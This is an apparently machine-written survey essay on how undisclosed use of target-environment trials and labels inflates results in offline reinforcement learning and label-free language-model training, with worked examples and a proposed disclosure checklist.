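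Ku reports all 24 combinations of model and prompt, so readers can see how many results the best scores were chosen from. Romanou and colleagues describe a different norm, in which an evaluation gives one accuracy figure from one fixed prompt. That figure doesn't show whether the developer tried other prompts first. Neither study examines how AI companies choose prompts for their own model reports, or how they choose scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and manages its attempts at a task. How often current reports disclose these choices therefore remains an open question.

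## Could a user test in the target environment? Evidence from reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning is meant for tasks in which trial runs are expensive or dangerous, such as driving, robotics and health care. A hospital, for example, may have records of past treatments and want a policy that works from the first patient. But researchers usually test their methods in simulators, where a trial takes only computing time. They can train dozens of policies on the same recorded data, run them all in the simulator, and publish the result of the best one. Their choice then depends on measured returns (the total reward collected in each run, or episode), which a hospital could not obtain without trying the policies on patients.

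### Offline methods tuned by trial runs

The standard way to choose hyperparameters in reinforcement learning is to run the resulting policies in the environment. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) objected to doing this in offline work, because it breaks the assumption that nobody can act in the environment and because users often can't run the policies there.

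Settings can also carry information from trials that somebody else ran. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a popular offline method that gives low values to actions the data do not cover. CQL's developers tuned its step size by running the learned policies in the environment, and they built it on online algorithms that were already tuned for the same environments. A researcher who adopts CQL's defaults benefits from these earlier trials even without running any.

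The code can contain target information too. Model-based methods learn a simulator from the recorded data and train a policy inside it. Jackson and colleagues point out that several of these methods copy the rule for ending an episode from the real environment, such as when a walking robot counts as having fallen. They kept the rule in their experiments for comparability, but call it an unrealistic assumption.

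Recent papers still tune by trial runs. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), on how long buses should wait at stops, chose its settings by simulating the policies in what it calls the "real environment". It describes this as common in the field, and separately tries selection from historical data alone. *Entropy-Regularized Adjoint Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows earlier work in tuning on two representative tasks from each domain, and keeps its search small to avoid overfitting. This limits access to the target domains but does not remove it, since the method still uses different settings for each domain.

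### What trial runs added to one method's score

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) measured how much this kind of tuning helped their own method in *RAMBO-RL*. RAMBO learns a model of the environment and trains a policy in it, while altering the model to make the policy do worse. This teaches the policy to avoid situations that the data do not cover. The two most important hyperparameters are the number of steps the model simulates at a time and how strongly RAMBO alters the model against the policy.

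For each dataset, Rigter and colleagues tried three combinations of these settings with five random seeds each, ran the policies, and reported the combination with the highest average return. They also chose among the same three combinations without trials, by picking the one with the lowest sum of the average and variance of the policy's estimated future reward late in training. They then trained five new seeds with the chosen settings. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

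| Datasets | Total, chosen by trial runs | Total, chosen offline | Average loss per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 for robot locomotion | 826.2 | 785.5 | 3.4 |
| 6 for maze navigation | 67.0 | 37.8 | 4.9 |

On locomotion, the version of RAMBO tuned offline still beat the best competing method, which scored 773.0 in total. On the mazes, where RAMBO did poorly anyway, tuning offline cut its score by almost half.

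Luck could explain part of the difference, because Rigter and colleagues used the same seeds to choose the settings and to report the score. If three combinations were equally good and returns varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best five-seed average would be about 3.8 points too high. But the published settings suggest that luck was not the main cause. On six of the locomotion datasets, the offline rule picked the same combination as the trial runs, and the new seeds averaged 86.5, against 85.5 for the original seeds. On the other six, the offline choice averaged 44.4 and the trial-run choice 52.2. The loss therefore came from the datasets where the rule chose differently, as expected if the trial runs had found better settings, although scores varied widely between seeds.

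The offline version also benefited from earlier trials. Rigter and colleagues included a combination with no adversarial changes because it had worked well on some datasets, and they used random actions in most of the maze simulations because these performed better. RAMBO's score of 785.5 comes from making only the last choice, among three good candidates, offline.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

A user who cannot run a policy has to estimate its return from recorded data, which researchers call off-policy evaluation. The estimate has the same role as a validator for classifiers, but it is harder to obtain because a policy's actions affect which states come next. The data show only what followed the actions actually taken.

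Paine and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation (FQE). It trains a neural network, Q(s, a), to predict the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the candidate policy afterwards. It works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of recorded steps, each with a state s, the action a taken there, the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Find the action a′ that the candidate policy would take in s′, which may differ from the recorded one.
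3. Compute the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where the discount γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count less.
4. Adjust the network to bring Q(s, a) closer to this target.
5. Repeat many times without changing the policy, then average the predicted value of the policy's first action over the recorded starting states.

Suppose a recorded step earned a reward of 2, the policy's next action is currently valued at 10, and γ is 0.9. The target is then 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. If nobody took that next action in a similar state, the value of 10 is only an extrapolation by the network. No recorded reward corrects it, yet it raises the values of all the states that lead there. FQE is therefore most reliable for policies that behave much like the people or programs that produced the data.

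FQE has its own hyperparameters, including network size, learning rate and number of updates. Comparing its estimates with true returns would show which values work best, but measuring true returns requires trial runs. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "chicken-and-egg situation". Paine and colleagues used the default settings of an existing program for all their tasks and found that the number of updates made little difference on the simpler tasks. They leave how to choose the other settings as an open problem.

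In supervised learning, a developer could use held-out data to choose between candidates. For value estimates, the obvious held-out test can favour the wrong candidate, as van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) explain in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*. The test compares each state's value with the reward received plus the value of the next state, and squares the difference. Suppose state A gives no reward and leads with equal probability to B, which gives a reward of 0, or C, which gives 100. Without discounting, the true values of A, B and C are 50, 0 and 100. These are off by 50 on the step from A and exact on the next step, so their average squared error is 1,250. The incorrect values 50, 25 and 75 are off by 25 on both steps, so their average squared error is 625. The test penalises the true values because they reflect how much the outcome depends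 on chance.

### Theoretical limits on choosing from recorded data

Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, choosing the best policy is as hard as estimating its return, even though choosing requires only the order of the returns. Their proof uses a method for choosing policies to estimate their returns. For example, if a policy's return is between 0 and 100, the proof adds an opening move to the task with two options: take a fixed reward and stop, or continue with the policy. If the selection method picks the policy over a fixed reward of 50, the return must be above 50, and the next fixed reward to try is 75. Seven comparisons narrow the return to a range of less than one point. A selection method that was always reliable could therefore also estimate returns, so it cannot need far less data than estimation does.

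Measuring returns can take a huge amount of data. Liu and colleagues show that, with A possible actions at each of H steps, the number of recorded episodes needed to choose a policy within ε of the best can grow like A^(H−1)/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With two actions and 21 steps, A^(H−1) is about a million. This happens when success depends on a long sequence of actions that rarely occurs in the data.

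Many practical tasks are easier than this. If all the candidates are equally good, any choice will do. FQE can be efficient when the data cover the situations every candidate would encounter and the network can represent the candidates' values. But a user may not be able to tell from the data alone whether these conditions hold.

### How well offline selection has worked

Paine and colleagues reached an optimistic conclusion. They trained 256 policies for each of several simulated tasks, including moving objects with a robot arm and steering a humanoid from camera images, and ran each policy for 100 episodes to measure its true return. Two of their three algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, and for these the rank correlation between FQE's estimates and the true returns was above 0.9 on most tasks. The third algorithm, D4PG, doesn't constrain the policy in this way,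 and ranking its policies on the humanoid tasks worked badly. The value estimates from D4PG's own training sometimes made it look like the best algorithm when it was the worst.

They recommend using algorithms that stay close to the data, re-estimating the values with fitted Q evaluation (FQE), and ranking policies by the estimated value of the starting states. They needed the true returns to arrive at this advice, but a user with a similar task can follow it without testing policies in the target environment.

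Liu and colleagues obtained much worse results on the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. They trained CQL policies on half of a sample of one million recorded steps and used the other half to select among them. Neither FQE nor their method, IBES, consistently did better than choosing a policy at random. IBES estimates how far each candidate's values are from being consistent with the rewards, and it can tune its own hyperparameters on held-out data. It works only if one of the candidates has nearly optimal values. A candidate whose values are all 100 times too large would still choose the best actions, but IBES would reject it. On small control tasks with data that covered all the candidates well, FQE chose policies nearly as good as the best one, so poor coverage is a plausible reason for its failure on Atari.

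Zhang and Jiang had more success on Atari with BVFT, which compares candidate value functions in pairs and needs no hyperparameters set by the user. It sometimes needed only a twentieth as much data as FQE. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, they also found BVFT far better than the simple squared-error test, but Liu and colleagues found almost no difference between the two on a task of the same name. The experiments used different candidates and data, so the ranking of selection methods seems to depend heavily on both.

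Newer methods may do better. Van der Laan and colleagues also compare candidates in pairs, but use only averages over held-out steps. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, their method was often more accurate than an earlier pairwise tournament. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) train a group of environment models on the recorded data, then choose settings using the models' predictions and the uncertainty in those predictions. Their tuning method, TOReL, did at least as well as selection by off-policy evaluation and was competitive with tuning by trial runs. A related method predicted returns with less than a quarter of FQE's average error on standard locomotion benchmarks. These results are the strongest evidence so far that trials can be avoided. However, RAMBO also lost little from offline tuning on locomotion, and it lost proportionally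 much more in mazes.

### Performance by number of trials

A user may be able to run a few policies but not hundreds. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) propose reporting the return a user can expect for each number of policies tried. They assume the user picks policies at random, runs them and keeps the best.

Suppose a method has five possible settings, whose policies return 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90. With one trial, the expected return is the average, 38. With two, there are ten possible pairs. The better policy returns 20 in one pair, 30 in two, 40 in three and 90 in four, which gives an average of 56.

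| Policies tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best return | 38 | 56 | 69 | 80 | 90 |

A rival method that always returns 50 is the better choice only for a user with one trial. If a paper reported only the best setting for each method, the scores would be 90 and 50, and that user would pick the wrong method.

If the returns are sorted from v₁ to v_N, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's formula for b trials is

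Σ vᵢ [ (i/N)ᵇ − ((i − 1)/N)ᵇ ].

This allows the same setting to be drawn more than once, so the values in the example fall to 52.4 for two trials and 61.5 for three. The rival still does better only with one trial. Their figures for the Hopper robot, calculated from other researchers' published results, match drawing without repeats. The table shows some of these figures.

| Method | Settings tested | 1 trial | 2 trials | 4 trials | 8 trials | All settings |
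|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,057 | – | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| PLAS | 15 | 1,475 | 1,833 | 2,096 | 2,316 | 2,507 |
| CRR | 12 | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,545 | 1,636 | 1,668 |
| BREMEN | 12 | 883 | 1,148 | 1,439 | 1,691 | 1,795 |

Behavioural cloning imitates the recorded actions. CQL's best setting beat behavioural cloning's by 653 points, but a user with up to four trials should expect a slightly higher score from behavioural cloning. CQL also had ten times as many settings to choose from, which raised its best score. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov then ran their own experiments on energy management, stock trading and an industrial control task, with the same search budget for every method. Behavioural cloning was again competitive when only a few trials were allowed.

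A user can combine offline selection with trials by running only the policies that an estimate ranks highest. The best estimate to use also depended on the number of trials, and choosing policies at random sometimes worked as well as using any estimate.

### When each trial is a single noisy episode

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov count the policies a user tries and assume that each trial reveals a policy's true average return. In practice, estimating that return may take many episodes, so Jackson and colleagues count episodes instead. They also distinguish four settings by how much the method interacts with the environment.

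| Setting | Trained offline | Contact with the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | One policy | None before deployment, and no changes afterwards |
| Selection before deployment | Several policies | A limited number of trial episodes |
| Selection after deployment | Several policies | Switches between policies according to their results in use |
| Offline-to-online | One policy | Continues training on new data |

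The undocumented tuning they found in many papers is effectively selection before deployment, with no stated limit on trials. Their protocol sets a limit and requires each method to use the same range of hyperparameters on every dataset, because choosing a new range for each task amounts to proposing a new method. They train 20 policies with random settings from that range and draw eight. A bandit algorithm then chooses which policy to run next, favouring those that have done well or have rarely been run. After each episode, they record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best. They repeat the simulation 500 times.

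None of the ten algorithms tested did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC ranked first for at least one number of trials on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. On the datasets that did not involve locomotion, the three model-based methods never ranked above sixth and did not beat behavioural cloning. The papers that introduced these methods tested them only on locomotion, so the methods' designs and hyperparameter ranges may have been fitted to it.

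More trials sometimes led to a worse choice. On one Hopper dataset, some ReBRAC policies, which Jackson and colleagues call "distractor policies", had a lower average return than others but a higher best episode. Suppose one policy always returns 80, while another returns 100 a third of the time and 40 otherwise, for an average of 60. After one episode of each, the worse policy looks better a third of the time. With three such distractors, each run for one episode, at least one looks better 70% of the time, and the expected true return of the chosen policy falls from 73 to 66. Further episodes would correct the mistake, but a user who can run only a few might stop too early.

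Jackson and colleagues also used the protocol to develop a new method, TD3-AWR, which combines parts of ReBRAC and IQL. At every number of trials, it outperformed ReBRAC on six of the nine datasets and IQL on seven. But they designed it after seeing how both methods performed on those datasets, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

### Games, new levels and real robots

In online reinforcement learning, the policy learns by acting in the environment, so training openly uses measured rewards. But tuning can use far more of them than a paper reports. Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues (2022) write in *No More Pesky Hyperparameters* that the vast majority of comparisons use well-tuned programs or report the best result of a hyperparameter search. If a paper reports that an agent learned a game in a million steps, but its developers tried 50 settings on that game, a user who had to repeat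 the search would need 50 million steps.

The usual remedy for video games is to tune on some games and test on others, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) recommend for Atari in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. They note that researchers had applied this rule inconsistently, with some tuning on the whole collection and others on each game separately. An agent with separate settings for every game may play well, but its scores are weak evidence that it could learn a new game without more tuning.

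Tuning and final evaluation also need separate random seeds. A seed determines a network's starting weights and often the random events in the environment, so a setting can score best because it happens to suit the seeds used for tuning. Training the chosen setting again with new seeds, as Rigter and colleagues did for the offline version of RAMBO, removes this luck but keeps the gain from selecting the setting.

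Researchers also call transfer between environments "zero-shot" if they train a policy in one environment and deploy it unchanged in another, such as new levels of a game or a real robot. This definition doesn't cover how they chose the checkpoint. If a laboratory trains a policy in simulation, tries ten checkpoints on the real robot and reports the best, its result depends on real trials even though training used no real data. Choosing the checkpoint in simulation, or on levels separate from the test levels, would support the stronger claim that the policy transfers without feedback from the target environment. It is unclear how often researchers use the target environment to choose checkpoints.

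### When a user can afford a few trials

Researchers can defend tuning by trial runs by pointing out that some users can do the same. A company that recommends films can show several policies to small groups of customers, and an engineer may be able to test a few controllers on a machine. Paine and colleagues' procedure ends by running the top-ranked policies in the real environment. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov argue that the right number of trials depends on the problem and the user's resources.

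The defence works only if bad policies do little harm. In the example with five settings, a user who tries them all finds the one that returns 90, but also has to run policies that return as little as 10. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that their measure is poorly suited to risky applications because it considers only the best policy found. A good final policy would not justify such a search for the hospital in the opening example.

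The user must also be able to run about as many trials as the developers did. Rigter and colleagues describe RAMBO's tuning as limited, since it compares only three combinations of settings. But they trained five seeds for each combination and scored every seed on 100 episodes, or 1,500 episodes per dataset. On a real robot, at one minute per episode, this would take 25 hours. A user who only wanted to choose a setting could run far fewer episodes, but the choice would be less reliable.

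A user who can easily run many trials has less need for offline learning. With an accurate simulator, they can train a policy in it directly or use the trial episodes as extra training data, much as labels held back for choosing a classifier can also train one. Simulated locomotion episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so RAMBO's 1,500 episodes could amount to 1.5 million steps, while *Entropy-Regularized Adjoint Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* used 500,000 to continue training its policies online. The defence is therefore strongest for users who can run enough episodes to compare a few policies but too few to train one.

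Wang and colleagues suggest a way to save trials when the agent will keep learning after deployment. They build an approximate simulator from recorded data, let the agent learn in it with each candidate setting, and deploy the setting that works best there. The simulator only has to be accurate enough to rank the settings, because the agent can correct its policy in the real environment. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) continues this line of work.

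## Does label-free training of language models depend on labelled checkpoints?

Developers who train a language model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning usually reward responses that reach the correct answer. Since 2025, several methods have trained models on problems without labelled answers. They reward a response if it agrees with the model's most common answer, or if the model is confident in it. Accuracy can rise and then collapse if this training goes on too long. A developer can see when to stop by tracking accuracy on labelled problems, but a user without labels may not be able to tell.

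### Rewarding the majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*, trains a model on the same questions that it will be tested on. It works as follows:

1. Give the model a question and sample 64 responses.
2. Extract the final answer from each response, and treat the most common one as the correct answer.
3. Keep 32 of the responses. Give each a reward of 1 if it has the majority answer and 0 otherwise.
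4. Adjust the weights to make the rewarded responses more likely and the others less likely.
5. Repeat with other questions, and take a new vote whenever a question comes up again.

Step 4 uses GRPO, which compares each response with the others to the same question. A response with reward r has an advantage of (r − mean)/(standard deviation), and the size of the advantage determines how strongly the response affects the weights. If 24 of the 32 responses have the majority answer, each of them has an advantage of 0.58 and each of the other eight has an advantage of −1.73. If all 32 agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from that question.

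With TTRL, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the 500 problems of MATH-500. These figures average 16 sampled responses per problem, and the measured gain can depend on how responses are generated. A smaller version of the model improved from 7.7% to 15.8% on AIME 2024 when its responses were sampled. But when it always chose the most likely next word, it scored 20.0% after training, the same as an earlier paper reported for the untrained model.

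### Why agreement can help and then harm

Suppose a model gives the right answer to one problem 40% of the time, more often than any wrong answer. On a second problem, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. Its average accuracy across the two is 35%. Rewarding the majority answer pushes accuracy towards 100% on the first problem and 0% on the second, so the average rises to 50%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct. By then, the right answer to the second problem no longer appears in the samples, so later votes cannot recover it.

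Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, found this pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024. The table gives the percentage of sampled answers that were correct and the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 answers was correct. EVOL-RL is their method, which also rewards varied reasoning.

| Model | AIME 2024, average answer | AIME 2024, any of 16 | AIME 2025, average answer | AIME 2025, any of 16 |
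|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0 | 32.4 | 5.5 | 30.0 |
| TTRL | 16.7 | 16.7 | 4.6 | 18.5 |
| EVOL-RL | 20.6 | 40.9 | 17.1 | 42.0 |

TTRL's two scores on AIME 2024 are equal because, after training, the model answered five of the 30 problems correctly every time and never solved the other 25. Its average accuracy rose, but it stopped solving some problems that it had sometimes solved before. On AIME 2025, which was not in the training data, its average accuracy fell by about a point, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell by more than a third.

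TTRL can also do better than the two-problem example suggests. In one run on AMC, another set of competition problems, average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the original model's majority-vote accuracy. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to taking new votes as the model improves.

They also observe that most rewards can be correct even when most majority answers are wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of rewards matched those the correct answers would have produced. Most responses were wrong in different ways, so they correctly received a reward of 0. But the few incorrect rewards can matter most. Suppose three of 32 responses share a wrong answer, one is right, and the other 28 give different wrong answers. Then 28 rewards are correct, but training still favours the shared wrong answer and penalises the only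 right one.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons a majority vote can be wrong. The first is sampling chance. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong one 35% of the time, the wrong one wins the vote about 30% of the time with 64 samples, but only about 3% with 1,000. The second is that the model's most likely answer is wrong, in which case more samples only make the mistake more consistent. Wang and colleagues note that this second error generally can't be identified without outside information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds such information by checking answers with a tool, which can correct a wrong majority.

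A user therefore can't tell from votes alone whether training is still correcting errors or has started to reinforce them. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when label-free training works, and some reported gains may come from contamination or from rewards unrelated to correctness.

### Accuracy at the peak and after it

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues continued majority-vote training well past the point of highest accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. Average accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly twice the untrained model's accuracy and 75% of the accuracy that training with correct answers eventually reached. Each step used 16 problems, so the peak came before the model had seen every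 problem once.

By step 1,200, the model wrote incoherent text followed by the answer 1 for every problem, so it could be right only when the answer was 1. This earned the maximum reward because all the responses agreed. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar collapse, in which majority voting briefly improved accuracy before accuracy fell to near zero. In one example, the model reasoned correctly but gave 0 as its final answer.

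Shafayat and colleagues found that a small labelled set was enough to stop training near the peak. They held out 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, and the checkpoint that did best on them was also close to the best on the other test sets. If a developer saved a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 1,200, choosing one of the 12 would convey at most 3.6 bits about the labels, but it could determine whether the user gets a model with doubled accuracy or one that answers 1 to every problem. The labels come from the training problems, so this procedure uses no target labels if AIME is the target, but the method as a whole is no longer label-free.

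Some alternatives need no labels. The collapse coincided with a sudden jump in the reward and in the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the original model. A user could watch for this jump and go back to an earlier checkpoint, although Shafayat and colleagues did not test such a rule. They did test two ways of preventing the collapse:

- taking all the majority votes once, from the original model, and keeping those answers fixed;
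- training only on the third of the problems with the largest majorities.

Fixed answers made training much more stable, with accuracy comparable to repeated voting. The easier problems prevented collapse for three passes through the data, also with a second model. A user can follow either procedure without labels, but showing that they work required labelled test results.

The collapse also occurs with rewards other than majority voting. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared rewards based on agreement and on confidence, and found that accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. The timing depended mainly on the original model, especially on whether it tended to be confident when it was right. They use the number of steps before collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training with correct answers.

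Small datasets are an exception. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 did not lead to collapse. They suggest that the model soon settles on one answer per problem and then receives no further training signal. With thousands of problems, there is always another one on which its responses disagree, so training keeps pushing it towards agreement until it gives the same answer to everything. The stopping point therefore probably matters less in TTRL's experiments, which used at most a few hundred problems at a time, than in label-free training on large datasets.

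Researchers can still measure how much a perfect stopping point would help, provided that they report it separately. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. On one task, the strong models began to copy the weaker models' mistakes, and their accuracy peaked before training ended. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to measure the benefit of stopping at the peak, but did not count this as a valid method because the situation they were studying has no such labels.

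### Which checkpoint the papers report

Zuo and colleagues trained for 80 passes on AIME 2024, 30 on AMC and 10 on MATH-500, basing the number on the size of the dataset. If they always reported the final checkpoint, they needed no labels to choose it. But an appendix describes three label-free measures that "inform the selection of the optimal checkpoint", without giving a rule, and the results tables don't show which checkpoint was used. The measures are the model's uncertainty, the reward and the share of responses with the majority answer. The last two are poor guides on large datasets because both are highest after a collapse.

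The instructions in the code repository, PRIME-RL's *TTRL* (2025), include a command for reproducing the AIME 2024 experiment but no rule for choosing a checkpoint, so it is unclear whether labels influenced TTRL's reported checkpoints. The repository also lists three further runs with accuracies of 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7%, which differ by at most one problem. This similarity makes it less likely that the gain came from one lucky run.

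Labels could also influence the choice of settings. Zuo and colleagues tried unsuitable values for the batch size and for the temperature, which controls how varied the responses are, on AIME 2024 itself. In the failed runs, the model's uncertainty stayed high throughout training, so a user could have recognised the failures without labels. Zuo and colleagues do not say whether they also used accuracy, which requires labels, to choose the final settings.

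EVOL-RL takes most of its general settings from TTRL, and with them whatever TTRL's developers learned from AIME 2024, which is also one of EVOL-RL's test sets. Its main addition is a reward for novelty. Responses with the majority answer receive between 0.5 and 1, and other valid responses between −1 and −0.5. Within each group, a response earns more if its reasoning is unusual. Its novelty is

u = 1 − (αs + (1 − α)m),

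where s is its average similarity to the other responses in its group, m is its similarity to the closest response of any kind, and α sets the balance between them.

Zhou and colleagues compared five values of α on five labelled test sets. Their default, 0.5, was best on all ten scores they report. We would expect this if they had chosen 0.5 from these results, but they present the comparison as a check on a default and don't explain how they first set it. The choice of α can't explain EVOL-RL's lead over TTRL, because even the worst value gave an average accuracy of 17.1% on AIME 2024 after training on MATH-500, compared with 10.0% for TTRL.

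The strength of the novelty reward mattered much more. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 was 27.0% without the reward, 43.2% at the default strength, 35.7% at twice the default and 16.4% at four times the default. The design gives a reason to avoid the highest values, since they allow an unusual minority response to earn more than a majority one. But it gives no reason to prefer the default to twice the default, because majority responses always earn more at both strengths.

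The EVOL-RL paper doesn't specify a checkpoint for its main results either, and one comparison suggests that the choice may matter. After training on MATH-500, TTRL found at least one correct answer in 16 attempts for 83.2% of the MATH-500 problems in the main table, but for 88.0% at step 180 in an appendix. EVOL-RL scored 93.8% and 93.9% respectively, so its lead is 10.6 points in the main table and 5.9 in the appendix. A later TTRL checkpoint in the main table could explain the difference, since this score tends to fall as TTRL training continues, but so could a separate run or a change in the evaluation. EVOL-RL is ahead in both comparisons, and its published curves level off instead of collapsing, so using target labels to choose checkpoints probably affects the size of its lead more than whether it leads.

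### A checkpoint rule based on difficult training problems

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose a checkpoint without a validation set. The method is designed for ordinary reinforcement learning, in which rewards depend on the correct answers. For each checkpoint, it takes the problems from the previous 100 training steps on which the model was least certain and averages the rewards on them. It then picks the checkpoint with the highest average. Uncertainty is measured by the average of −ln p over the words or word parts in a response, where p is the probability the model gave to each.

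Each step covers eight problems with eight responses each, so 100 steps cover 800 problems. If the rule keeps the most uncertain 3%, the score depends on 24 problems and 192 responses, which the training program has already generated and graded. The validation method in the comparison needed eight new responses to every validation problem at each of ten checkpoints. The rule avoids this computation and doesn't need a labelled validation set, but it still needs correct answers to the training problems.

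Nguyen and colleagues tested the rule on three small models, three training sets and four test sets. They compared five ways of choosing a checkpoint, and the rule did best in 6, 9 and 5 of the 12 comparisons on the three training sets respectively. However, they used accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four test sets, to choose the percentage of problems to keep for each model and training set. Counting ties, the rule had the highest average accuracy in 8 of 9 comparisons on MATH-500 but in only 13 of 27 on the other test sets. That is still more than the roughly one fifth expected by chance, although many of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs.

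The rule is unlikely to solve the stopping problem for majority-vote training. Once a model gives the same answer to every problem, its responses earn nearly the maximum reward, even on the problems where it is least certain. Because the rule favours checkpoints with high rewards on those problems, it would favour the collapsed checkpoint.

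## What a report must disclose for hidden labels to be counted

Zuo and colleagues could have said in one sentence whether they used labels to choose TTRL's reported checkpoints. Other hidden selection is often just as easy to disclose, because developers know how they chose their models and usually still have the scores. The table lists seven disclosures and the selection that each can reveal or miss.

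| Disclosure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The selection rule for every setting and checkpoint, and the data behind it | Oracle selection of checkpoints in a paper that tuned its hyperparameters without target labels | Inherited settings, or a search range narrowed using target results |
| The number of target labels and of looks at target scores, including abandoned runs | A long search behind a single published result | Looks that nobody recorded, and target results read in other papers |
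| A stopping point fixed in advance | Any departure from the rule, such as keeping an earlier checkpoint | Oracle selection of the other settings |
| Label-free and oracle scores for the same candidates | How much the result depends on target labels | Target labels used to develop the validator |
| A baseline trained on the same labels | A method that makes poor use of its labels | Labels that the developers did not count |
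| The scores of all candidates | A winner that is far better than a typical candidate | Candidates left out of the list |
| Selection code and logs | A rule that differs from the one in the paper | Deleted runs and choices made by hand |

A report must state which data was used to select the model, as well as the selection rule. "We kept the most accurate model" could describe selection on held-out source data or on target data. If training stopped at a fixed point, the report must also explain how that point was chosen, since developers may have taken it from earlier runs on the target.

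A look is each time a developer sees a score measured on the target. A script that prints target accuracy after each of 25 epochs gives the developer 25 looks, even if the developer always keeps the last checkpoint, because the printed scores can influence the next run. Looks during abandoned runs count for the same reason. Developers who set a query budget in advance should report the limit and the number of looks they used.

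### A worked disclosure for 1,000 candidates

Suppose a group develops a method for adapting a birdsong classifier from garden recordings to forest recordings, with ten equally common species. The group has 500 labelled forest recordings. The organisers of a benchmark hold another 2,000 and keep their labels secret. The group trains with 40 settings and saves 25 checkpoints from each run. With invented results, a complete disclosure could look like this:

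| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target task | Recognising ten bird species in forest recordings |
| Training data | Labelled garden recordings and unlabelled forest recordings |
| Target labels | 500, all used for selection and none for training |
| Candidates | 40 settings × 25 checkpoints = 1,000 |
| Selection rule | Highest accuracy on the 500 labelled recordings; the later checkpoint wins a tie |
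| Looks at target scores | 1,000 in the final search, plus 200 with a loss function that the group abandoned |
| Inherited choices | Network and range of learning rates from a paper on speech recognition |
| Label information in the final choice | At most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits |
| Accuracy of the candidates on the 500 recordings | Lowest 31.4%, median 65.2%, highest 77.8% |
| Accuracy of the chosen model on the hidden labels | 74.6% |
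| Accuracy without adaptation on the hidden labels | 62.0% |
| Accuracy of a supervised model trained on the 500 labels, on the hidden labels | 76.2% |
| Released code | Training and selection scripts, with a log of all 1,200 scores |

The chosen model did 3.2 points worse on the hidden labels than on the 500 used for selection. Luck could easily explain the drop. If all 1,000 candidates had a true accuracy of 75% and made independent errors, the highest score on those 500 labels would average about 6 points above that. But the chosen model is still about 9 points better than the median candidate.

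The group could have chosen from the same 1,000 candidates by other rules, and what it may claim depends on the rule. The next table assumes that the group submits all the chosen models together, so no hidden score can influence a choice. For now, it also assumes that the 200 earlier looks never happened.

| Selection rule | Label information | Accuracy on hidden labels | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|---|
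| Default setting, last checkpoint | 0 bits | 66.0% | No target labels used |
| Best score on a validator fixed in advance | 0 bits | 68.1% | No target labels used |
| Default setting, best of 25 checkpoints on the target labels | At most 4.6 bits | 69.3% | Weights trained without target labels, checkpoint chosen with 500 |
| Best of 40 settings on the target labels, last checkpoint | At most 5.3 bits | 72.4% | Weights trained without target labels, settings chosen with 500 |
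| Best of all 1,000 on the target labels | At most 10 bits | 74.6% | Oracle result: an estimate of what the best candidate can do |

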